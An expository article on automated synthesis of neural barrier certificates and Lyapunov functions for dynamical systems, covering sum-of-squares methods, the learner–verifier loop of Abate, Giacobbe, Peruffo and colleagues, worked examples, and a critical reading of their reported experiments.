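# Mirco Giacobbe and the automated synthesis of neural barrier certificates

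## Barrier certificates before 2020 and the first neural ones

A barrier certificate is a function whose existence proves that a dynamical model never reaches its unsafe states. A dynamical model uses a differential equation to describe how the state of something, such as an aircraft in flight or a chemical reactor, changes over time. Researchers have searched for barrier certificates by computer since 2004, for most of that time among polynomials. In 2020 some of them began using neural networks. They train a network until the function it computes looks like a barrier certificate, then run a separate program to prove that it is one. The network is part of the proof, and the model being verified need not contain a neural network.

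The computer scientist Mirco Giacobbe co-wrote two of the three main papers from the Oxford-centred group that developed this approach. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), by Alessandro Abate, Daniele Ahmed, Giacobbe and Andrea Peruffo, describes how to train networks to be Lyapunov functions. These are energy-like functions that fall along every trajectory and so prove that a model settles at an equilibrium. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020), by Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, extended the method to barrier certificates and was published in 2021 at TACAS, a conference on verification tools. *FOSSIL* (2021), by Abate, Ahmed, Alec Edwards, Giacobbe and Peruffo, presents a software tool that synthesises both Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates.

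### The safety problem

The state of the model is x, a list of n numbers such as positions and speeds. The differential equation dx/dt = f(x) gives the direction and rate of movement at every state. The domain X contains all the states under consideration, the initial set X0 contains the states where the model may start, and the unsafe set Xu contains the states it must never enter. The model is safe if no trajectory that starts in X0 and stays within X reaches Xu.

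An engineer can test a model for safety by picking a starting state and simulating the equation forward in small steps. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, explains that no number of simulations amounts to a proof, because the initial set contains infinitely many states and an unsafe trajectory may start between two that the engineer tried. Each simulation also has to stop after a finite time. In an example from Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, the initial set contains an equilibrium, a point where the model can rest. Trajectories that start closer and closer to that point take longer and longer to leave it, so no finite time horizon covers them all.

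Another approach is to compute the set of all reachable states, or a set that contains it. But nonlinear differential equations rarely have closed-form solutions, and numerical methods take a lot of computation. A barrier certificate doesn't require solving the equation.

### Three conditions

The idea rests on the Lie derivative, the rate at which a function B changes as the model moves. By the chain rule it is the gradient of B multiplied by f:

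dB/dt = ∇B(x) · f(x) = (∂B/∂x₁) f₁(x) + … + (∂B/∂xₙ) fₙ(x)

The right-hand side needs only the formulas for B and f, never a trajectory. A differentiable function B is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every state in X0.
2. B(x) > 0 at every state in Xu.
3. ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 at every state in X where B(x) = 0.

Suppose, for contradiction, that all three conditions hold and some trajectory still gets from X0 to Xu. B starts at or below zero and ends above zero. Because B changes continuously, there is a last moment at which it equals zero, and after that it is positive. B therefore cannot be falling at that moment. But the third condition requires B to be falling wherever it is zero, so no such trajectory exists.

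A small example that can be checked by hand is the system dx/dt = −x + y, dy/dt = −x − y, whose trajectories spiral in towards the origin. Let X be the square from −4 to 4 on both axes, X0 the disc of radius 0.5 around (1, 0), and Xu the disc of radius 0.5 around (3, 0). The candidate certificate is B = x² + y² − 4, which is zero on the circle of radius 2. Every point of X0 is within 1.5 of the origin, so B is at most 2.25 − 4 = −1.75 there. Every point of Xu is at least 2.5 from the origin, so B is at least 6.25 − 4 = 2.25 there. The Lie derivative is 2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y) = −2(x² + y²), which equals −8 everywhere on the circle. All three conditions hold, so the model is safe for all time.

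The straight wall B = x − 2 also separates the two discs. Its Lie derivative is −x + y, which equals +1 at the state (2, 3) on the wall, so the motion there crosses the wall in the wrong direction. The candidate fails even though the model is safe. A failed candidate therefore doesn't show that a model is unsafe, only that a proof of safety needs a different function. Prajna's thesis proves the converse result that, under some technical assumptions, every safe model has a barrier certificate, though the certificate may be too complicated to find.

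The strict inequality in the third condition matters for soundness. Prajna and Jadbabaie originally required only that the Lie derivative be at most zero where B = 0. Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems* that this weaker condition is unsound in degenerate cases, meaning that it can certify a false claim. For example, let a single variable move to the right at constant speed, dx/dt = 1, with X0 running from −2 to −1 and Xu from 1 to 2, and take B = x³. B is negative on X0 and positive on Xu, and at its only zero, x = 0, the Lie derivative is 3x² = 0. The weak conditions all hold, yet every trajectory from X0 enters the unsafe set. Prajna's thesis already had the strict version in 2005, but the weak one has continued to appear in print, including in the conditions as Peruffo and colleagues state them.

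### Searching among polynomials

To find a certificate, Prajna and Jadbabaie fixed a template, a polynomial of chosen degree with unknown coefficients. A quadratic template in two variables is c₁x² + c₂xy + c₃y² + c₄x + c₅y + c₆, so the search is for six numbers. The three conditions then become requirements that certain polynomials are never negative.

Deciding whether a polynomial in several variables is ever negative is NP-hard, so Prajna and Jadbabaie asked instead whether it is a sum of squares of other polynomials, which guarantees that it is never negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². Such a decomposition exists exactly when the polynomial can be written as ZᵀQZ, where Z is a vector of monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding Q is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

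The sets enter through multipliers. Describe each set by an inequality, so that Xu is where g_u(x) ≥ 0, X0 where g_0(x) ≥ 0, and X where g(x) ≥ 0. The solver must then find B, a polynomial λ, and sums of squares σ_u, σ_0 and σ such that, for a small positive number ε, each of these is a sum of squares:

- B − ε − σ_u g_u
- −B − σ_0 g_0
- −∇B · f − σ g − λB

The product σ_u g_u is nonnegative on the unsafe set, so the first line forces B to be at least ε there. The second line works the same way on the initial set. In the third line, λB is zero wherever B = 0, so the Lie derivative is at most zero at those states. Subtracting another small constant in that line makes the derivative strictly negative there.

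The remaining obstacle is that the product λB multiplies unknowns by unknowns, which makes the problem non-convex. The simplest solution is to set λ to zero, which requires that B never rise anywhere in the domain. This condition is sound even with a non-strict inequality, and the hand-worked circle above satisfies it, but it rules out many valid certificates. Alternatively, one can fix λ and solve for B, then fix B and solve for λ, and repeat. Prajna and Jadbabaie applied this method to a controller that switches on and off under an outside disturbance. Over three rounds, the size of disturbance for which they could prove safety rose from 0.005 to 0.625 to 1. The method can get stuck at a local optimum.

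This sum-of-squares (SOS) method became standard and is still in use. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) applies it to check candidates that a language model generates. The computation it requires depends on the number of rows in the matrix Q, which grows with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial. Q has 6 rows for a quartic in two variables and 495 for a polynomial of degree 8 in eight variables. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis to Unbounded Domains by Dropping Archimedean Condition*, put the practical limit at a few hundred rows.

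Numerical error is a more serious problem. *Pegasus* (2020), a paper on generating invariants for continuous models, describes a sum-of-squares (SOS) proof as an identity between polynomials. The identity must hold exactly, but semidefinite solvers compute in floating point and stop when the constraints hold to within a tolerance. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) puts their usual accuracy at around 10⁻⁸, with no guarantee for SOS problems. Subtracting 10⁻⁸ from (x − 1)², which is never negative, makes it negative near x = 1. Certificates often reach their limits in this way, so an error this small can invalidate them. In *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, Roux (2022) shows a solver's proposed invariant for a small program, with two coefficients of −5 × 10⁻⁷, and cautions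 that such output can be wrong "without warning".

This problem is not rare. In *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013) plot a false barrier certificate produced by numerical error, and report that the error grows with the size of the matrix and the degree of the template. Results from richer templates are therefore less trustworthy. Sogokon and colleagues say that numerical inaccuracies leave most certificates from SOS methods "subtly incorrect", and they adjusted the coefficients of one of their own certificates by hand.

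The usual remedy is to round the coefficients to exact fractions (0.41667 becomes 5/12) and check the result with exact symbolic algebra. This restores soundness when the check finishes, but on Wu and colleagues' benchmarks, the symbolic methods in Mathematica failed to finish for several candidates of degree 5 in only three variables.

### The first neural certificates

*Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks*, which Hengjun Zhao, Xia Zeng, Taolue Chen and Zhiming Liu presented at the HSCC conference in April 2020, replaced the polynomial template with a small neural network. They describe it as the first work, to their knowledge, to represent barrier certificates for continuous models this way. The network takes the state as input and outputs one number, B(x). The method is flexible because a network can approximate a very wide range of shapes, and because f may contain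 exponentials and sines, which the SOS method handles only after someone rewrites or approximates the model.

The usual building block of such networks, the ReLU function max(0, x), has a kink at zero and so no derivative there, while the third barrier condition needs a gradient everywhere. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a smooth version, the Bent-ReLU:

a(x) = 0.5x + √(0.25x² + ε), with ε = 0.0001

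The activation function equals 0.01 at x = 0, where ReLU equals 0, and is almost identical to ReLU away from zero. The chain rule then gives the network's gradient layer by layer. In the paper's example, a toy network with two hidden neurons has B = 1.9602 and a gradient of (0.2300, 0.5299) at the state (1, 0). The model's velocity there is (0, −2/3), so the Lie derivative is 0.5299 × (−2/3) = −0.3533.

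Training data come from a dense, regular grid over the domain, with separate grids for the initial and unsafe sets. Two-variable models used 256 points along each axis, or 65,536 in all, and a three-variable model used 128 along each, or about 2.1 million. At 128 points per axis, eight variables would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ points. The loss, which training minimizes, adds a penalty for each grid point that breaks a condition: a positive B in the initial set, a non-positive B in the unsafe set, or a non-negative Lie derivative where B is close to zero. The last penalty covers a belt of states around the boundary because B is exactly zero at hardly any grid points. Small tolerances added to each penalty push the network to satisfy the conditions with some margin.

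A loss of zero means that the conditions hold at the grid points. If B is steep, the belt is thin, and part of it can lie between grid points, where no penalty applies. Zhao and colleagues therefore scale the network down whenever its gradient grows too large. This widens the belt, and a positive multiple of a barrier certificate is still a barrier certificate. They estimated that the running example needed a gradient of at most about 1.6 along the coarser axis of the grid, but they relaxed the limit to 6 in practice, so the scaling is a useful precaution but not a guarantee.

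The guarantee comes from a check after training with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. The solver searches for a violation, which is a state in X0 with B > 0, a state in Xu with B ≤ 0, or a state in X with B = 0 and a Lie derivative of at least zero. If it proves that no such state exists, the conditions hold at every point of the continuous sets, including the points between those on the grid. Peruffo and colleagues later used both Z3 and dReal. Z3 gives exact answers on polynomial formulas but cannot handle exponentials or sines. dReal can handle them, and its "no solution" answers are reliable, though a solution it reports may be spurious within a small error bound.

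Zhao and colleagues used iSAT3, which works with intervals of numbers. To make its job easier they replaced the Bent-ReLU and its derivative with bands of straight-line pieces, and proved symbolically that the true curves lie inside the bands. The price is some slack, and a network that really is a barrier certificate may fail the check because of it. When that happens, Zhao and colleagues raise the tolerances and continue training from the weights they already have, which costs much less than the first round. (Peruffo and colleagues describe a failed check in this method as restarting the training from scratch, which does not match the original account.)

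The procedure worked on all four case studies with a single hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons, though the first round of training took between about 6 and 53 minutes. One case study was a polynomial model on which earlier researchers had failed with polynomial templates of degree 6, and Zhao and colleagues had failed with degree 8. Another contained an exponential and a squared sine. Failed checks did not change the grid of training data in any of the four, whereas the counterexample-guided loop of Abate and colleagues adds each failing state to the training data.

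## The learner and verifier loop, from stability in 2020 to safety in 2021

Finding a neural certificate means finding network weights for which the conditions hold at every state in the domain. Counterexample-guided synthesis (CEGIS), a procedure from program synthesis, breaks this into two smaller searches. A learner adjusts the weights until the conditions hold at a finite set of states. A verifier then keeps the weights fixed and searches the whole domain for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and trains again. If it proves that there is none, the network is a certificate and the loop ends.

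Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate had already used such a loop to find Lyapunov functions in *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (2020), but the user had to supply a template (a formula with unknown coefficients). Abate and colleagues, now including Giacobbe, replaced the template with a neural network.

### Proving stability with a network

Let the equilibrium be at the origin. A Lyapunov function V is zero there, and at every other state in the domain it satisfies two conditions:

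- V(x) > 0
- ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0

The network has no biases, and its activation functions are zero at zero, so V(0) = 0 holds automatically. In the experiments each hidden neuron squares its input. With two state variables, two hidden neurons and output weights of 1, the network computes

V = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)²

This is never negative, so nearly all the training goes into making V fall along the motion.

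The loss uses the leaky ReLU, a function LR(p) that equals p when p is positive and ap when p is negative, where a is a small positive constant. Writing V̇ for the Lie derivative ∇V · f, each sampled state contributes

LR(V̇ + ε) + LR(−V + ε), with ε = 0.01

An ordinary ReLU would give zero as soon as both conditions held with margin ε, and training would stop at a candidate that only just passes. With the leak, the loss keeps falling slightly as the margin grows beyond ε. If a is 10⁻⁴, a state where V rises at a rate of 5 adds 5.01 to the loss through the first term, while one where V falls at the same rate subtracts about 0.0005, so violations dominate the loss until training removes them.

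The verifier uses the SMT solver Z3 to search the domain for a state other than the origin with V̇ ≥ 0, and separately for one with V ≤ 0. If Z3 proves that neither exists, V is a Lyapunov function. Any state it finds is a counterexample, which the loop adds to the training data along with 20 random states from its neighbourhood. Abate and colleagues found that when they added only one or two states at a time, training could overfit to them, and the next counterexamples were often close by.

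Their worked example is the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y. It settles at the origin from every starting state, but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it over the whole plane, so they looked for a Lyapunov function on a disc of radius 100. The two-neuron network took three rounds. Z3 found a state where the first candidate failed and another where the second failed, and the third candidate passed.

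A hand calculation shows the kind of function that training must produce. The obvious candidate, V = x² + y², has the derivative V̇ = 2x²(y − 1) − 2y². This equals 16,192 at the state (90, 2), which is inside the disc, so V rises there. Giving y more weight fixes the problem. For V = x² + 2500y², the derivative is 2x²(y − 1) − 5000y². Where y is not zero, this is negative because y − 1 is at most y²/4 and x² is below 10,000. Where y = 0, the derivative is −2x², which is negative except at the origin. The network computes this function with weights 1, 0, 0 and 50.

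The same argument works for a disc of any radius γ if the coefficient of y² is γ²/4, which is 62,500 at radius 500. A larger domain therefore needs a more lopsided function, and the run times reflect this. The table lists some of the total times, in seconds, that Abate and colleagues report for this system.

| Hidden neurons | Radius 10 | Radius 50 | Radius 100 | Radius 200 | Radius 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
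| 2 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 3.68 | 48.17 | timeout |
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.96 | 3.03 | 53.17 | 72.09 |
| 50 | 1.63 | 7.02 | 11.46 | 30.89 | 12.01 |
| 200 | 11.41 | 110.25 | 119.40 | 301.71 | 371.65 |
| 10, then 5 | 2.28 | 3.26 | 222.12 | timeout | timeout |
| 100, then 50 | 9.74 | 158.09 | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Times mostly rise with the radius and the size of the network, but not always. A network with 50 neurons took less time at radius 500 than at radius 200. The initial samples are random, so chance probably affects single entries. Adding a second layer makes the solver's queries harder, because squaring twice gives a polynomial of degree 4 instead of 2. Of the five two-layer networks, only one finished at radius 100 and none finished at larger radii.

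Two squaring neurons can express every positive quadratic function of x and y, including x² + 62,500y², and 200 neurons can express no more. So although Abate and colleagues suggest that a small network may lack the flexibility to cover a large domain, the limit here can't be in what the network can represent. When extra neurons help, it must be because they make a good function easier for gradient descent to find.

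In a comparison on four systems, restricted to states with no negative coordinates, the method reached radii of 500, 100, 1000 and 1000. The earlier template method and Neural Lyapunov Control, a 2019 method with a similar loop, both reached radius 1 on all four. Neural Lyapunov Control also had to exclude a small ball around the origin, so it guarantees only that the system stays near the equilibrium, not that it settles there. SOSTOOLS, a standard package for the sum-of-squares (SOS) method, did better than the networks on the first system, where Z3 confirmed its function out to radius 800. It reached only 25 on the second, and Z3 timed out checking its output on the other two.

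### A network and a loss for barriers

Peruffo and colleagues then adapted the loop to barrier certificates, in the TACAS paper that Giacobbe did not co-write. A Lyapunov function must meet the same two conditions everywhere except at one known point. A barrier certificate B has separate conditions for the initial set, the unsafe set and the boundary B = 0, the only place where its Lie derivative Ḃ matters. That boundary is unknown before training and moves each time the weights change. The learner therefore keeps three batches of samples, for the initial set, the unsafe set and the whole domain, and the verifier adds each counterexample to the batch it concerns.

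The neurons now have biases, and the activations go beyond squares. Peruffo and colleagues choose a maximum order γ and divide each polynomial layer into γ portions. Neurons in the first portion leave their input as it is, those in the second square it, those in the third cube it, and so on. With γ = 5 and five hidden neurons, the layer outputs one term of each power from 1 to 5. The network as a whole is then an ordinary polynomial that the solver can read as a formula. (They also used tanh activations in one case study.)

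Stacking such layers raises the degree quickly. The paper gives the degree of a network with k layers of order γ as kγ, but it should be γᵏ, because composing polynomials multiplies their degrees. Three cubic layers therefore give degree 27, not 9. In two variables, a polynomial of degree 27 has up to 406 coefficients, compared with 10 for a cubic. Peruffo and colleagues found that deep networks trained more robustly, so they kept the depth and alternated polynomial layers with linear ones. A cubic layer between two linear layers still gives a cubic. The linear layers help with training but add nothing to what a sufficiently wide cubic layer can represent.

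The loss has one part for each condition. For the initial set, the average runs over terms of the form

ReLU(B(s) − τ₀) − α · satReLU(−B(s) + τ₀), with α = 10⁻⁴ and τ₀ = 0.1

The first term penalises a sample s where B is too high. The second, as in the Lyapunov loss, rewards a sample that is correct by a comfortable margin. Peruffo and colleagues found that without it, training often stopped at candidates that barely satisfied the conditions, which the solver then easily refuted. The function satReLU is a ReLU that stops growing at a cap, so training can't keep lowering the loss by improving one condition and neglecting the others. The part of the loss for the unsafe set is the same with the sign of B reversed.

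As printed, the offset τ₀ means that a sample in the initial set with B = 0.05 breaks the condition but incurs no penalty, and even receives a small reward. The offset in the Lyapunov loss enforces extra margin instead, so this may be a misprint. The offset affects only how quickly the learner finds a good candidate, because the solver still verifies each one.

The third condition needs a different treatment. Samples almost never land exactly on the boundary, so Peruffo and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues before them, use a belt of states around it. At first they penalised samples in the belt where B was rising. Training often brought this penalty down by reshaping B until the belt contained no samples at all, whatever width they chose for it. They therefore removed the penalty and kept only a reward for samples in the belt where B falls:

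L_d = −(1/N) Σ satReLU(−Ḃ(s) + τ_d)

An empty belt now receives no reward, so training favours a belt that contains samples. In the experiments, the belt runs from B = −0.1 to infinity, so the reward covers every sample on the unsafe side of the boundary but only those in a thin strip on the safe side.

### Searching for violations

When the learner finishes a round, the loop translates the network into a formula and the verifier looks for a state that satisfies any of these:

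1. x is in X0 and B(x) > 0.
2. x is in Xu and B(x) ≤ 0.
3. B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) > 0.

The third query is by far the slowest, because it combines a high-degree equation with a very thin region. The verifier therefore runs the other two first and skips the third if either yields a counterexample. A candidate that is positive somewhere in the initial set needs more training regardless of its Lie derivative.

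If the third query times out, the verifier replaces B = 0 with |B| < 0.05 and tries again. Some of the states it then finds are not real violations, since B may decrease on the boundary itself and increase only nearby. Adding these states to the training data requires extra rounds, but Peruffo and colleagues report that it makes the next candidate more robust. If the relaxed query has no solution, neither does the original, because every solution of the original also solves the relaxed version.

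A single counterexample gives the learner little information, and generating more with the solver is slow because each call repeats the whole search with the known states excluded. Peruffo and colleagues instead sample random points around the first counterexample. Because B is continuous, many of these points are likely to violate the condition too. The method then moves each point along a gradient to make the violation worse, towards higher B in the initial set, lower B in the unsafe set, and higher Ḃ near the boundary. Computing these gradients from the network takes very little time, so the learner gets a batch of large violations from one solver call.

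### What the solvers guarantee

Because Z3 is exact on polynomial formulas, every state it returns is a real violation. However, its worst-case running time on these formulas grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. It also cannot handle networks with tanh activations or models with exponentials or sines.

dReal handles all of these, but only its "no solution" answer is exact. It works to a precision δ, which Peruffo and colleagues set to 10⁻⁶, and its other answer means only that the formula has a solution once every equation and inequality is loosened by δ. Suppose that the highest value of B in the initial set is exactly zero. The candidate satisfies the first condition, but dReal may still report a violation, because B comes within 10⁻⁶ of being positive. The error can cost a valid candidate its certificate but can't give a certificate to an invalid one.

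The loop can be sound even though its learner is not. Training uses floating-point arithmetic on a finite sample and may produce an invalid candidate, but the loop accepts a candidate only if the verifier returns "no solution".

Soundness does not guarantee that the loop will terminate, as both papers acknowledge. A continuous domain contains infinitely many states, so the verifier could keep finding new violations forever. The chosen network may be too small to express any certificate, or gradient descent may miss one that exists. If the model is unsafe, no certificate exists. Both papers set time limits. After a timeout, the user does not know whether the model is unsafe or the search failed to find a certificate that exists.

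### A gap in the third condition

A solver proves only the formula it is given, so that formula must be correct. In the 2020 preprint of the TACAS paper, the third condition allows Ḃ to equal zero where B = 0, so the verifier searches for counterexamples where Ḃ > 0. Sogokon and colleagues had warned about this weak condition in a 2018 paper that Peruffo and colleagues cite.

The earlier example of an unsafe model, dx/dt = 1 with B = x³, passes all three queries. The third applies only to the state x = 0, where Ḃ is zero, not greater than zero. Z3 must therefore report no violation, and the loop would return x³ as a proof of safety. The learner can produce this candidate, since a single cubic neuron with weight 1 and no bias computes it.

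Ghorbal, Sogokon and Platzer (2015) point out in *A Hierarchy of Proof Rules for Checking Positive Invariance* that where a function's gradient vanishes, its Lie derivative is zero along any vector field, so a zero there gives no information about how the model moves.

A function can meet all three printed conditions even when the model is unsafe. Let g be any differentiable function that is at most zero on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set, and let B = g³. The gradient of B is 3g²∇g, which is zero wherever B is zero, so B meets the conditions for every possible f. In the spiral example, x − 2 failed as a certificate, but (x − 2)³ passes. A layer with cubic neurons can compute the cube of any linear function, so whenever a line or plane separates the two sets, some choice of weights meets the printed conditions.

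The simplest fix is to require Ḃ < 0 wherever B = 0. The verifier then searches for a point where B = 0 and Ḃ ≥ 0, and in the example it would find x = 0. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020), *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) and FOSSIL all use this strict form.

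The strict condition can rule out a certificate even when a system is safe. In the system dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x, every trajectory circles the origin at a constant distance. The function x² + y² − 4 correctly separates the inside of a circle from the outside, but it fails the strict condition because its Lie derivative is zero everywhere. Maghenem and Sanfelice, in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, describe an earlier theorem that applies here. If f is smooth and the sets meet certain assumptions, a strict certificate exists exactly when the model stays safe under some small disturbance. The circular system does not, because a slight outward push adds up over time.

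A second repair keeps the weak inequality but requires the gradient to be non-zero wherever B = 0. In *Characterizing Safety*, Konda, Ames and Coogan give a mirror image of the same cubic counterexample. They also state a version of Nagumo's theorem, a classical result on sets that trajectories can't leave, which shows that this repair is sound if only one trajectory passes through each state. Peruffo and colleagues require only that f be continuous, which doesn't guarantee that uniqueness. For dx/dt = 3x^(2/3) and B = x, the gradient is 1 and the Lie derivative at x = 0 is zero, yet the trajectory x = (t − 1)³ runs from −1 to 1. The strict condition rejects this B as well.

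The relaxed query that Peruffo and colleagues use after a timeout would also close the gap. For B = x³, it finds violations such as x = 0.1, where B = 0.001 and Ḃ = 0.03. Maghenem and Sanfelice note that the weak inequality is enough if it holds throughout a neighbourhood just outside the set where B ≤ 0. A "no solution" answer to the relaxed query proves that it does.

This does not show that any published certificate is wrong. A false certificate would pass the original query only if its gradient vanished at exactly the right place, which is unlikely with trained weights. Adding 0.001x to the cubic makes its Lie derivative at zero positive, and the original query then detects the failure. Training also rewards a falling B near the boundary, which pushes candidates away from the degenerate case. Anyone who has a certificate's formula can check it by rerunning the third query with Ḃ ≥ 0.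 If the query has no solution, the certificate is valid.

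## What the TACAS 2021 experiments showed

Peruffo and colleagues tested the loop on eight models, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and report a certificate for every one. They took four of the models from Zhao and colleagues:

- Darboux has two variables, polynomial dynamics and an unsafe set with a parabola as its edge.
- Exponential has the dynamics dx/dt = e^(−x) + y − 1, dy/dt = −sin²x.
- Obstacle is an aircraft that flies at constant speed and steers around an obstacle of radius 0.2. Its steering rule contains sines, cosines and a fraction.
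- Polynomial has the dynamics dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x + x³/3 − y. Its initial and unsafe sets each consist of a disc and an L-shaped region.

The other four models were new. One is a hybrid model that switches between two differential equations when x changes sign, and the others have four, six and eight variables. dReal checked the first four models and Z3 checked the rest, with a time limit of 60 seconds.

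The table gives the results from the October 2020 preprint. Times are in seconds and cover all rounds. The sample counts exclude any counterexamples the loop added later.

| Model | Hidden neurons | Learning | Verification | Samples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 10, 10, 10; cubic | 27.2 | 0.04 | 500 | 1 |
| Exponential | 10; cubic | 13.9 | 0.01 | 500 | 2 |
| Obstacle | 10; quadratic | 19.6 | 0.01 | 500 | 1 |
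| Polynomial | tanh network | 64.3 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Hybrid | 3; quadratic | 8.97 | 15.51 | 500 | 8 |
| 4 variables | 2; linear | 76.75 | 0.17 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 6 variables | 2; linear | 74.92 | 1.30 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 8 variables | 2; linear | 95.83 | 74.62 | 1,000 | 2 |

### The Darboux model in full

The equations are

dx/dt = y + 2xy
dy/dt = −x + 2x² − y²

The domain is the square from −2 to 2 on both axes. The initial set is the square with x between 0 and 1 and y between 1 and 2. The unsafe set contains the states where x + y² ≤ 0, which lie on or inside a parabola that opens left from the origin.

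The network has three hidden layers of ten neurons each. The first and third are linear and the second uses powers up to three, so B is a cubic polynomial in x and y. About 260 weights and biases determine its ten coefficients. The learner trained on 500 random samples for 27.2 seconds. dReal then took 0.04 seconds to check B and found no violation, so the loop ended after one round.

This is the model on which polynomial templates of degree 6 and degree 8 had failed. Yet a straight line is enough:

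B = 0.5 − 0.6x − y

In the initial set, x is at least 0 and y is at least 1, so B is at most −0.5. In the unsafe set, x is at most −y², so B is at least 0.6y² − y + 0.5, which is never below 1/12. On the line y = 0.5 − 0.6x, the Lie derivative equals −0.92x² + 0.16x − 0.05. Its maximum is about −0.043, so even the strict form of the third condition holds.

The degree-8 search failed because it imposed a stronger condition. Zhao and colleagues required dB/dt ≤ λB at every state in the domain, with λ fixed at 0, −0.5 or −1. The line can't satisfy this for any constant λ. At (0, 2), B is −1.5 and its derivative is 2.8, so λ would have to be at most −1.87. But at (0, −2), B is 2.5 and its derivative is 5.2, so λ would have to be at least 2.08. If λ may vary with the state, as in the original SOS method, then λ = 0.1 + 1.8x − y works everywhere. Success on this benchmark therefore supports checking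 the derivative only on the boundary more strongly than it supports the need for a neural network.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that two newer tools still fail on Darboux because they represent sets by intervals, which can't tightly enclose its parabola-shaped unsafe set.

### A hundred repeats

The loop relies on random samples, so a single run might succeed by luck. Peruffo and colleagues therefore ran each benchmark 100 times and report that the loop consistently found certificates. Darboux and obstacle took one round every time. The hybrid model took one to ten rounds, averaging 1.9, so the eight-round run in the table was unusually long. The other five models always took two rounds.

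Some of the repeat figures don't fit the single runs. In the repeats, Z3 took between 0.32 and 1.13 seconds per call on the 4-variable model, but in the single run two calls took only 0.17 seconds in total. The repeat figures for four variables are almost identical to those for six, so a copying error is possible.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues later ran FOSSIL from ten random starting networks per benchmark. It succeeded in 70% of runs on the 6-variable model and 80% on the 8-variable one. This suggests that reliability on these models depends on the implementation and its settings, but it does not contradict the earlier repeats, because FOSSIL is different software.

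### The hybrid model as printed

In the preprint, the hybrid model has dx/dt = y everywhere. Where x < 0, dy/dt = −x − 0.5x³, and where x ≥ 0, dy/dt = x − 0.25y². The domain is a disc of radius 2 around the origin. The initial set is a disc of radius 0.5 around (−1, −1), and the unsafe set is a disc of the same radius around (1, 1).

With these definitions the model is unsafe. Take the trajectory that starts at (−0.7, −0.7), inside the initial set. As long as x is negative, x² + y² + x⁴/4 stays constant at 1.04. The trajectory swings to the left, turns back and crosses x = 0 at y = 1.02. From there the second equation gives

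y² = 4x − 8 + 9.04e^(−x/2)

At x = 1 this makes y about 1.22, which puts the state well inside the unsafe disc. The trajectory stays in the domain until then, so no valid certificate exists for the model as printed.

The preprint may have swapped the two regions. If the second equation applies where x < 0, then x and y both start negative and keep falling until the trajectory leaves the domain, so the model is safe. Such a swap would explain why Z3 accepted the network's certificate. Until someone checks the code, the hybrid result is evidence only about some variant of the printed model.

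### Speed against the earlier neural method

Adding learning and verification times gives the following totals, in seconds.

| Model | Peruffo and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 27.2 | 75.7 | 2.8 |
| Exponential | 13.9 | 245.3 | 18 |
| Obstacle | 19.6 | 4,168.6 | 213 |
| Polynomial | 64.3 | 2,366.3 | 37 |

The difference in training data is even larger. On the obstacle model, the loop started from 500 samples, while the earlier method used a grid of 2,097,152 samples.

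The ratios are less exact than they look. Peruffo and colleagues say that they ran the rival training code themselves, but their training times for the obstacle and polynomial models, 3,165.3 and 1,731.0 seconds, match the averages that Zhao and colleagues had published to the nearest tenth of a second. Two different computers are unlikely to agree that closely, so these two figures are probably copies. The other two times differ from the published averages, at 54.9 seconds instead of 341.45 for Darboux and 234.0 instead of 637.48 for the exponential model.

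The reruns were about six and three times faster than the published averages, so an actual rerun of the obstacle model might have been faster too. If it were six times faster, training would take roughly 510 seconds, still 26 times as long as the new method took. The new method is probably faster on that model, but the factor of 213 is unreliable.

The verification times for Zhao and colleagues' method all come from their own paper, because their public code did not include the verification step. The two solvers were also given different tasks. Zhao and colleagues' solver, iSAT3, checked a network approximated by straight-line pieces, while dReal checked a short polynomial for three of the four models. Zhao and colleagues ran iSAT3 on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. On the obstacle model the reported times differ by a factor of 100,000, but it is impossible to tell how much of that is due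 to the solver, the network or the computer. In the preprint's abstract, Peruffo and colleagues claimed a verification speed-up of up to five orders of magnitude, which they reduced to three in the published version.

The rival method's training times cover only the first round, and its verification times only the final check, whereas the new method's totals include every round. Leaving out the further training in between and any failed checks favours the rival.

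Peruffo and colleagues attribute their method's speed to starting with a small random sample and adding counterexamples. On the Darboux and obstacle benchmarks, however, the first candidate passed, so the loop added no counterexamples. The largest speed-up in the comparison must therefore come from the smaller sample, the loss function or the polynomial network. The paper does not test these factors separately.

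### Sum-of-squares candidates and exact proofs

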